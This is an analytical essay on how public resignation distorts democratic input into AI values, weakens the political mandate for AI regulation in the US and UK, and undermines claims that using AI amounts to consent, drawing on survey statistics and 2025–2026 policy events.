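According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research in both fields, major AI companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. If so, people who expect their input to have little effect are being realistic.

Resignation could distort an exercise that gathers public input into AI values in three ways. Resigned people may not take part, those who do may ask for less than they want, and the exercise's designers may then mistake modest requests for satisfaction.

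### If resigned people stay away

Suppose a developer invites 10,000 people to say whether its chatbot should follow strict limits on the use of personal information. Of these, 6,000 want strict limits, and half of that group is resigned. Among the other 4,000, a fifth are resigned. Of the resigned people, 2% take part, compared with 8% of everyone else.

| | Want strict limits | Do not want them |
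|---|---|---|
| People invited | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Resigned | 3,000 | 800 |
| Resigned people who take part (2%) | 60 | 16 |
| Others who take part (8%) | 240 | 256 |
| Total heard | 300 | 272 |

The developer hears from 572 people, and 52% of them want strict limits, but the true figure is 60%. A clear majority looks like a nearly even split, although nobody lied or miscounted.

Resignation does not bias the result if it is equally common on both sides. If half the people in each group were resigned, the developer would hear from 300 people who wanted strict limits and 200 who did not, so measured support would still be 60%. If a fifth of those who wanted limits and half of those who did not were resigned, measured support would be 71%, which is too high.

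All these rates are invented, and no exercise on AI values has measured the real ones. There is some reason to expect the error to run in the same direction as in the first example, because people who are content to leave developers alone are seldom resigned. But British supporters of AI regulation are more politically active than its opponents, and Americans with degrees are more resigned about their data and more likely to take part in politics. These patterns could shrink or reverse the error.

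### How a tiny correlation produces the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which measures how divided people are. ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that ρ averages zero in a random sample because a person's opinion doesn't affect whether she is included.

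In the example, N is 10,000 and n is 572, so the middle term is about 4.06. For a yes-or-no question, σ is the square root of the product of the yes and no shares, √(0.6 × 0.4), which is about 0.49. The error is −0.0755, or about 7.5 percentage points too low. Dividing the error by the middle term and σ gives a correlation of about −0.038.

A correlation that small would be easy to miss, since it means that 5% of people who want strict limits take part, compared with 6.8% of the rest. Yet it makes the 572 answers about as accurate, on average, as a random sample of 42 people.

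The example may be too pessimistic. *Six Statistical Senses* puts the correlation between answering a survey in 2016 and voting for Donald Trump at about −0.005, which would move this result by only one point. But the middle term grows with the population, so if 1,000 people answered on behalf of 260 million American adults, a correlation of about −0.0003 would produce the seven-and-a-half-point error.

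Inviting more people does not help if the same kinds of people stay away. With 100,000 invitations, the developer would receive 5,720 answers, and measured support would still be 52%. The usual margin of error would shrink from about four points to a little over one, so the developer would be more confident in the wrong answer. Statisticians call this the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India in 2021, an online survey that typically had 25,000 respondents overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 37 points on average. A designed survey about a tenth of the size was off by 14 points.

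### Why weighting may not remove it

Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If too few older women answer, each one who does counts for more. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes the aim, in Meng's terms, as reducing the correlation between whether people take part and what they would answer. Weighting by age and gender reduces the correlation caused by resignation only to the extent that resignation varies with age and gender.

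If the 10,000 people are half men and half women, with the same opinions and the same amount of resignation in each half, the 572 who answer will also be half men and half women. The sample then matches the population by gender, so weighting by gender changes nothing and measured support is still 52%. Hadfield and Konya warn that a demographically representative sample can still mislead if the people within each group selected themselves. The online survey in India was also weighted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines the same problem in a poll for the 2024 American presidential election.

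International exercises are further from being representative, even on demographics. Hadfield and Konya score samples from 0 to 1 by how closely they match the world's population. The Global Dialogues score almost perfectly on gender alone, but average only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. A sample of 1,000 could reach about 0.79 at best.

### If people ask for less than they want

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people lower to fit what they believe is available. The fox's indifference is a poor justification for keeping the grapes from him, even if it makes doing so seem harmless, since he stopped wanting them because he could not have them.

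Ruth, the bookkeeper, could ask for too little even if her preferences hadn't changed. Suppose a developer asks what its assistant should do with confidential records. She wants it to forget them at the end of each session, but thinks the company would never agree, so she asks for a warning message instead. She still wants the records forgotten. If she were like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, she would say, after some years of warning messages, that a warning is all anyone needs.

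A developer that trained on either answer would build an assistant that issues warnings and keeps the records. Its users would then have even less reason to imagine an assistant that doesn't keep records.

Not every lowered preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. Someone who used to expect a chatbot to be right every time, and now asks only that it admit when it is unsure, may have learned something about chatbots. It is also condescending to tell people that they don't want what they say they want. A fairer test is to offer people what they stopped asking for and see whether they want it again. When Apple let iPhone owners refuse tracking with one tap, a great many did, which suggests that years of being tracked had not made them like it.

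The design of an exercise can also make requests more modest. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses that the researchers had chosen, so a ranking could only show which of the four they preferred, although people could say more in their written explanations. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, moderators removed statements that were technically infeasible or concerned what the product could do. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, gives the example of a participant who wanted to keep people with criminal records from using AI. The moderators had a practical reason, since a constitution can't control who opens an account. But people's requests to AI companies often concern access, data or price, which an exercise about a chatbot's behavior leaves out.

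The rule for choosing principles could magnify the effect of a little hopelessness. The software had divided participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree by the same figure for the other group, so a principle needed support from both. The cut-off was effectively 0.723, equivalent to just over 85% agreement in each group.

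Suppose 88% of people in both groups favor a demanding principle. If they all vote for it, it scores 0.77 and gets in. If one in ten of them votes "pass" because they think no company would accept it, agreement falls to 79% in each group and the score falls to 0.63. The principle then drops out, even though hardly anyone opposed it. "The AI should be respectful" doesn't face this risk, because nobody thinks it is too much to ask.

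Agents that speak for people could make this worse. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people. An agent had more influence over the final budget when it was told to write at greater length, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. A resigned person might well tell her agent to keep it short and go along with the others. If so, resigned people would have less influence than others, even if everyone had an agent.

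### If modest requests look like satisfaction

OpenAI summarised its results by saying that people "largely agree with the Spec". The 80% agreement is evidence that the rankings were similar, but it doesn't show that participants approved of the Spec, because people can rank options in the same order without liking any of them. Participants also judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another, as OpenAI acknowledges.

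The agreement may still be genuine. Most people probably do want a chatbot to be honest and to admit uncertainty, two of the principles on which OpenAI found the most agreement. But contented people and people who expect nothing better can produce the same level of agreement. To tell them apart, a designer has to ask something else, such as whether the best response was good enough.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop a majority text from hiding disagreement, using a national AI model for Denmark as its example. The model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and would show the minority's wording beside the majority's for each contested provision. A later revision could then adopt the minority's text, and anyone could see if the same group kept losing.

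Marking provisions as contested would help people who turn up and disagree, but it would do much less for the resigned. Anyone who wants a provision marked this way has to show that the disagreement is about values, persists after discussion and is shared by a whole section of society. People who think argument is pointless are the least likely to do this, so a provision they dislike but don't challenge would be recorded as settled. Beltoft and colleagues also simulated the process and found it stable when half the citizens had bad intentions, as long as three-quarters of the deliberating body had good ones. But the simulation tested resistance to sabotage, not whether the process would account for the views of people who never took part.

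### Do paid samples already solve this?

A defender of these exercises can say that the calculation applies to open consultations, where people volunteer because they care. Survey companies instead invite people by age and region, many of whom sign up to earn a little extra money. They don't need faith in Anthropic to take part, and feeling hopeless about AI doesn't reduce their need for the money.

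Surveys do reach people who doubt their input matters, which is a strong reply to the worry that resigned people stay away. In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 48.7% said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. The question was about communities, not AI, but people with little faith in participation had evidently taken part. American pollsters have also reached many people who feel they have little or no say over AI.

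Payment can help even if it does not fully equalise participation. If it raised the participation rate to 30% among resigned people and 40% among the rest of the 10,000, the developer would receive 2,100 responses for strict limits and 1,520 against. Measured support would be 58%, and most of the error would be gone.

But people have to join Prolific before anyone can invite them, so a paid panel is not a random sample. Two-thirds of the ninth round's participants were under 35. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, notes that academic studies on Prolific typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Anthropic's exercise also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. The researchers had good reason to screen participants, since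 people in the pilot who knew nothing of the subject wrote nonsense, but the screening would also have removed anyone who had given up following the news about AI.

Professional surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate among adults under 60. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be due to chance, and the median error was 9.8 points. Some respondents may have lied about being vaccinated, so self-selection may not explain all of the error.

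Citizens' assemblies come closer to random selection because organisers write to people who have not signed up for anything, though most still decline. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and offered to pay those it chose, but fewer than 2,000 people put themselves forward. The organisers then picked 110 of them by lottery, balancing the group by concern about climate change as well as by age and education. An assembly on AI could similarly balance its members by whether they think the public can affect AI.

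Even a perfect random sample would address only the problem of who takes part. A resigned person who accepts $10 to answer questions may still ask only for a warning message, even though she wants the records forgotten.

### Better questions and honest replies

One remedy is to ask people what they would want if they could have it. A developer could truthfully tell a random half of its participants that it would adopt whichever principle won, and ask the other half in the usual way. If the first half asked for more, then the answers gathered in the usual way reflected lowered expectations. The developer would also have to explain the drawbacks of each principle, since people will ask for anything that seems to have none. For example, an assistant that keeps no records cannot remind Ruth what she did last month.

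This would work for people who are holding back. A developer might have to give people who have stopped wanting something a few weeks with an assistant that forgets confidential records, and then ask which version they would keep.

Measuring efficacy when people enter would help the developer correct for those who stay away. In the example, 76 of the 572 participants were resigned, or 13%, compared with 38% of everyone invited. If the developer knew both percentages, it could count each resigned answer about 2.9 times and every other answer about 0.7 times, and estimated support would be 60%. By the formula Hadfield and Konya use, this weighting would make the sample about as precise as an unweighted sample of 374 people, which is a small loss of precision in exchange for the correction.

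The developer would first need a good estimate of how many people are resigned, and it could not get that from the people who accepted its invitation. The correction also assumes that the 76 think like the resigned people who did not take part. If the most resigned people want the strictest limits and never respond, the weighted figure will still be too low. The 374 would then be falsely reassuring because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, this standard measure accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for any selection bias that remains.

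Participation might also reduce resignation itself. The summary of the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* says that participation "builds deep public legitimacy", but gives no figures. Better evidence comes from Oregon, where a panel of randomly selected citizens studies a ballot measure and sends every voter a page of findings. Knobloch, Barthel and Gastil reported in *Emanating Effects* (2020) that voters who knew about the panel or used its findings tended to gain in political efficacy. But Oregon's voters could use the findings at once because they were about to vote on the measure, whereas nobody votes on a Model Spec.

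Whether consulting the public increases support seems to depend largely on what officials do with the advice. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians different accounts of how a government had reached a decision. Compared with those who read about an ordinary decision by politicians, participants were more supportive when they read that the government had consulted a citizens' panel and adopted its recommendations, and less supportive when they read that it had consulted the panel but not followed its advice.

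In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the climate proposals of 150 randomly selected French citizens. He then rejected some, and his government weakened others. When the citizens graded the government's response in early 2021, the average was 3.3 out of 10.

Publishing what happened to each request is therefore a good remedy only if the developer adopts a fair number of them. A list of rejections would confirm what resigned people already believed. Publishing it would still be more honest than silence, and giving reasons might soften the effect, but the developer would find it harder to recruit those people next time. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. That independence would stop a company from choosing the questions,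 but would not by itself oblige the company to follow the answers.

Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the designers of such an exercise should specify how much power participants will have. They think it is legitimate to ask for advice without promising to take it, as long as nobody confuses that with handing over the decision. OpenAI partly did this when it wrote that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy than those lower down. If a developer told people this before they answered, Ruth could spend her evening on the rules that were open to change.

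## Whether public silence weakens the mandate for regulation

Unlike developers, who can choose whose opinions to gather, legislators answer to everyone who votes, and American voters have given them mixed signals about AI. Large majorities want it regulated, yet hardly anyone chose a candidate for that reason in the November 2026 midterms. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters afterwards what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

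### Why legislators discount a quiet majority

A mandate is the authority that voters give politicians to carry out a policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that she wants strict rules for AI companies but choose a candidate based on the price of groceries.

Suppose a representative has 100,000 voters, and 60,000 of them want strict AI rules. If 1% of those 60,000 would switch their votes over the issue, she gains at most 600 votes by supporting the rules. If an industry-funded advertising campaign could turn 1% of all her voters against her, she might lose 1,000. She could therefore decide to avoid the subject even if she knew exactly what the public wants.

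Estimates of AI's salience vary widely depending on the question asked. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April about what would matter to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls.

| Question | Source | Result |
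|---|---|---|
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, cited by Mills | 1% said AI |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | NBC News, cited by Reason | 3% said AI data centres |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (asked of congressional staff) | Punchbowl News | 6% included AI or data centres; 93% included inflation and the cost of living |
| How much did data centres matter to your vote? | Exit polls, described by CBS News | A major factor for over half |

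Polls that let voters name only one most important issue can understate concern about AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined. Some who chose the economy may also have been thinking of AI, since Reason notes that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity. The exit polls probably overstate concern, because people asked about a single issue tend to say that it matters.

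Another reason few people vote on AI is that the candidates may agree about it. If both oppose a data centre, nobody can vote against it by choosing between them. An article in Reason uses this to explain why Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The share of voters who say AI "drove" their vote may therefore be low because politicians had already given way to the public.

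### When power keeps people quiet

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the absence of complaint can be an effect of power. He distinguished three dimensions of power. The first is winning open disputes, as when a company defeats a bill. The second is keeping a subject off the agenda so that no dispute takes place. The third is shaping what people want, or think possible, so that they never form a grievance.

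One of his main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed rules on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel dominated, did not do so until 1962. Crenson concluded that US Steel had hardly needed to lobby, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage others from raising the subject.

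John Gaventa tested Lukes's ideas in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a poor coal-mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had acquired most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. The residents had many grievances, including bad housing and strip mining, but for decades they made few demands. Gaventa traced this to repeated defeats. Miners had gone on strike in the early 1930s and lost, and people who depended on one employer for work and housing risked both by protesting. Eventually they stopped trying, and their children grew up without seeing anyone challenge the company.

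An outsider could have mistaken this for contentment. But assuming that quiet people are secretly unhappy is also risky, because researchers can then attribute their own grievances to anyone who does not complain. Gaventa therefore looked at what happens when the balance of power shifts. If the powerful lose some of their hold, or the powerless gain allies and resources, people whom power had silenced should start to make demands, while contented people should stay quiet. Some residents of the valley did begin to challenge the company in the early 1970s, with help from new community organisations.

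Lukes's third dimension, in which power keeps people from forming a grievance, fits American opinion on AI rather badly, because most people readily tell pollsters that they want more regulation. They also haven't been defeated over AI for decades, as the valley's residents were over their own grievances, although privacy campaigners, who have waited decades for a comprehensive federal law, might see their experience as similar. The second dimension is more plausible. A legislator may keep AI off the agenda because she fears what the industry could spend against her, and voters who never hear the subject debated have little reason to raise it.

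### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have denied states that regulated AI access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

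Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI in April 2025, with support from 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. They claim only that the Senate's vote against the ban matched public opinion, "whatever motivated lawmakers". The poll came before both votes, so the opinion it measured can't by itself explain why the House accepted the ban and the Senate rejected it.

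Attention to the ban changed more than opinion about it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the House bill without knowing that it contained the ban. By July, state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had objected publicly. These officials had their own reason to object, since the ban would have taken power from them. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the vote margin overstates how many senators opposed it.

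Public opinion may still have helped, since a Republican governor risks less by defying a Republican president when most of the party's voters agree with the governor. But it seems to have worked through officials who had the power to resist, and Ruth could have stayed silent throughout without changing the result.

### Later attempts to override state laws

Supporters of pre-emption, the use of federal power to override state law, soon tried again. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies that month found that 57% of voters opposed this and 19% supported it, according to *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a collection of polls compiled by the advocacy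 group Public Citizen. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 43% to 25%, but about a third of them took neither side, so their opposition may have been less firm than it first appears.

Congress left pre-emption of state AI laws out of the defence bill. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. Public opinion may have restrained Congress, but it did not stop Trump, who cannot run again.

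In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

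In about a year, proposals in Congress had gone from a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze with audits. Opponents had evidently made pre-emption harder to pass without concessions. Most opponents on record are organised groups, such as labour unions, consumer advocates and the privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt since December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC was still making its case at the end of November 2026.

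State laws give some support to the view that a quiet public is no great problem. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Public opinion did not save the bill, and polls on it had given conflicting results depending on how they described it. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a narrower law that drew on their report. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law passed without a mass movement, and most Californians probably never heard of either bill.

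### What the industry's money bought

The two largest networks of AI super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums but cannot coordinate with candidates, have opposite aims. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races.

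Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote his state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry donors behind Leading the Future helped defeat Bores without getting an opponent of AI regulation nominated.

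They did worse in November. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Totals of races won and lost can overstate an industry's defeat or its success. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that super PACs backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But more than two-thirds of the $250 million was cryptocurrency money, so these losses are not clear evidence of how voters see AI. A high success rate would also have meant little, because it can come from backing safe candidates, which rewards friends and makes a donor look powerful. *How crypto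 and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

White argues that the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress depended heavily on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened it. This resembles Crenson's account of US Steel, and researchers could use it to apply Gaventa's test to legislators. If members of Congress who had avoided AI start to support strict rules in 2027, and if those who had most reason to fear the super PACs change the most, fear probably helped keep them quiet. But Democrats also won control of Congress in the midterms, so researchers would have to compare members who served both before and after the election.

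### When the question was on the ballot

On the same day, voters decided 41 local measures related to data centres. Mills reports that they approved 27 that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centres and other projects, though Reason counted two exceptions.

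Unlike the people at the crowded council meetings, most people who voted on the measures had presumably come to the polls to choose a governor or a member of Congress and found the question on the same ballot. Those who had thought protest useless could vote no with almost no extra effort. This would count as a shift in power under Gaventa's test, because the ballot gave ordinary residents the decision, and they did not behave like contented people.

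They were not entirely quiet beforehand, though, and the places that held these votes were probably the ones where opposition was already strong. The measures were also about buildings, not AI models.

Politicians seem to have noticed the mood before the election. At the event Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their private polls. Abbott lost to a Democrat, and according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres.

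This is the best American evidence that public opinion moved politicians, but it does not establish a mandate for national AI regulation. Republicans were unpopular for many reasons, as Reason says. Mamo was wary of treating opposition to data centres as a national mandate, since some places want the investment. The voters he had listened to "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI", but felt that the world was less and less in their control. Legislators can reasonably conclude that voters are unhappy, but they will struggle to work out which law voters want.

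### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025, the government had not published a bill, although 85% of respondents to Diffusion.Au's survey that winter wanted stronger laws. Majority support and a winning party's manifesto promise are together about as close to a formal mandate as British politics offers.

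The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. If that is correct, they thought annoying Washington would do them more harm than disappointing voters. Few Britons had made their support depend on the bill.

Musicians, writers and other artists had more success on AI and copyright. In December 2024, the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. Elton John and Paul McCartney campaigned against this, the House of Lords repeatedly voted for amendments to protect artists, and the government's consultation received about 11,500 responses. Only 3% of those who answered the consultation's questionnaire supported the proposal, and ministers stopped calling it their preferred option.

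The artists' success suggests that the government responded more readily to a loud minority than to a quiet majority. It doesn't prove that ordinary people would win if they spoke up, because the artists had fame and money at stake. On that evidence, silence weakened the mandate in practice. It is much less certain that resignation caused the silence, because the artists had a specific proposal to oppose, while everyone else was waiting for a bill.

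### People may not know that others agree

Some supporters of regulation may stay quiet because they think they are in the minority. In *Americans experience a false social reality* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked more than 6,000 Americans to estimate national support for major climate policies, such as a carbon tax. Actual support was between 66% and 80%, but the average estimates were between 37% and 43%. People in every state and demographic group examined underestimated support.

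People who have no idea often guess around 50%, which would make a popular policy seem less popular than it is. But these estimates were below 50%, so most participants seem to have thought that only a minority of Americans supported policies that most Americans supported. Someone who believes that has a reason to think collective action will fail.

Nobody appears to have run an equivalent study on AI, asking people both whether they want it regulated and how many others they think do. The error might be smaller for AI, because people hear complaints about it from both sides, whereas climate policy has divided the American parties for decades. It could also be larger, because AI has had less attention in election campaigns, so people have had fewer chances to learn what others think.

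Correcting the mistake might not make people act, either. In the climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues, telling people how widely others in their country shared their concern did not increase tree planting. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates planned to join a democracy march. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed. If Ruth learned that most bookkeepers wanted strict AI rules, she might leave the letter-writing to them.

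Officials' misperception of public opinion may be more damaging. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate support for several policies in their districts or states. The staff were often badly wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information tended to be less accurate. When the public does not write in, lobbyists are left to tell staff what it wants.

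### Why a quiet majority might be enough

A defender of quiet majorities can argue that a mandate depends on what people want, not on how loudly they say it. Counting only protests would give extra weight to people with free time and strong feelings, while a good poll counts someone who never speaks out and a full-time campaigner equally.

Majority support for regulation has been fairly stable. In April 2025, 58% wanted strict regulation, close to the 59% in the Rutgers survey in the summer of 2026. The questions and samples differed, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign that support was temporary.

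Public opinion on regulation could still divide along party lines. Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference to opinion on regulation once they allowed for ideology, age and other characteristics. By October 2026, however, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, whose beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow their politics. The researchers think politicians could exploit this. Regulation might therefore lose some of its bipartisan support if AI became a more prominent issue, which gives its supporters a reason to be careful about wanting the public to be more vocal.

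Low public attention can also let experts write better rules. Voters angry about electricity bills ended up with restrictions on buildings, while California's experts, working with much less public attention, helped produce reporting requirements for developers. But the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that organised businesses usually get their way on subjects that voters ignore, because politicians then depend on them for expertise. An AI regulator that drew little public attention would therefore need its own specialists and rules against hiring from the companies it supervises.

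### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An experiment in New Mexico suggests a way to test whether legislators fail to follow the majority because the public is silent or because they don't know what it wants. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson polled voters on a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. They reported in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) that representatives who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, without anyone having to protest.

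Researchers could repeat this with an AI bill and add a third group of legislators, whose supportive constituents would also get help contacting them. If the poll results alone changed votes, a quiet majority would be enough once legislators knew about it. If votes changed only when constituents got in touch, silence would be weakening the mandate.

That would still not show why people were silent. To find out, the researchers would ask constituents beforehand whether they thought people like them could affect AI policy, and how important the subject was to them. Suppose those who cared but felt powerless rarely wrote, even with help, until they learned that a legislator in a neighbouring district had changed her vote after hearing from constituents. Their silence would look like the silence in Gaventa's valley. If most of the silent people said that AI mattered less to them than rent or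 health care, and news of the neighbouring vote did not lead them to write, low salience would be the better explanation.

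## Whether resigned use of AI counts as consent

A legislator can commission a poll to find out what silent voters think, but a company rarely needs to ask people, because the law often lets it treat a click or the lack of an objection as permission.

People who say that the public has consented to AI may mean that users have agreed to a product's terms, that people whose posts or records trained a model did not opt out when they had the chance, or that society has accepted AI because so many people use it.

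Ruth's accounting software shows how these claims differ. She clicked "accept", so the company can say that she agreed to its terms. Her clients haven't accepted any terms, although her notes about them may help to train the model, and most of them don't know there is anything to opt out of. None of them has said that AI should be used more widely in bookkeeping. Even with Ruth's agreement, the company therefore needs another justification for using her clients' details.

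### The conditions for valid consent

Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called it "moral magic" because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) borrows her phrase and argues that most consent in privacy law is a fiction that gives companies unearned legitimacy.

Consent is valid only if a person has the relevant information, understands it, decides voluntarily, and has a real option to refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, similarly requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

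Most online agreements fall short of informed consent, whether or not the people accepting them are resigned. Solove cites one study in which only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence, and another in which making people click "I agree" raised readership by 1%. Reading the terms would not be enough either. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he writes that after studying privacy for a quarter of a century he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about it. He would have to question the engineers and review the algorithms and training data at each of thousands of organisations.

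Resignation is a separate problem, because well-informed people can be resigned too. In the 2015 Annenberg survey, they were more likely to be.

### The user who understands and gives in

Suppose Ruth reads all of the new terms. She understands that the company will train its model on her notes, that models sometimes reproduce their training data, and that nobody can reliably remove the notes afterwards. She dislikes all of this but clicks "accept" because refusing seems pointless.

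Resignation alone does not mean that any of the four conditions is unmet. But if Ruth is right that refusing is pointless, she has no real option to refuse. If she is wrong, she has misunderstood her options, even though she understood the terms.

Disliking the terms does not by itself rule out consent. A commuter who resents the price of her train ticket still agrees to pay it. But the commuter's refusal, though hard for her, would have an effect, because the railway gets no money from her if she stays at home.

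Suppose the company would train on Ruth's notes whatever she clicked. Her click then doesn't give it permission, because people can only give permission if they can also withhold it. Similarly, a patient who nods after the surgeon has said he will operate regardless hasn't authorised the operation, though she may be glad of it. The philosopher John Locke described a man whom people carry, fast asleep, into a locked room where he finds someone he has longed to see. He stays willingly, but he could not have left. Unlike Ruth, who is unwilling, contented users of a product they can't avoid are in much the same position as this man, and it would be silly to call them victims.

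More often, refusing achieves only a little. Ruth could spend three weeks moving her files to another program and find nearly the same terms there. In that case, how voluntary her click is depends partly on who made the alternatives so poor. A company that stores her files in a format no rival can open has made it harder for her to leave, and shouldn't cite her staying as agreement.

Suppose she is wrong, and the settings menu has a switch that stops the training. If the company buried the switch or gave it a misleading label, it helped to cause her mistake and can't fairly benefit from it. Suppose instead that the company asked her plainly, with two buttons of the same size, and she clicked "accept" because her experience with other companies had left her resigned. It is hard to see what more this company should have done, and taking her at her word doesn't obviously wrong her. Her click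 would still be poor evidence of what she wants, so the company shouldn't present it to a regulator as approval.

### Does using AI mean accepting it?

Locke also gave the classic argument for society-wide consent. Hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government, so in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) he argued that people consent tacitly by enjoying what it provides. He applied this to landowners, lodgers staying a week, and even travellers on the highway. The argument that people must accept AI, since they keep using it, also infers consent from enjoyment of a benefit.

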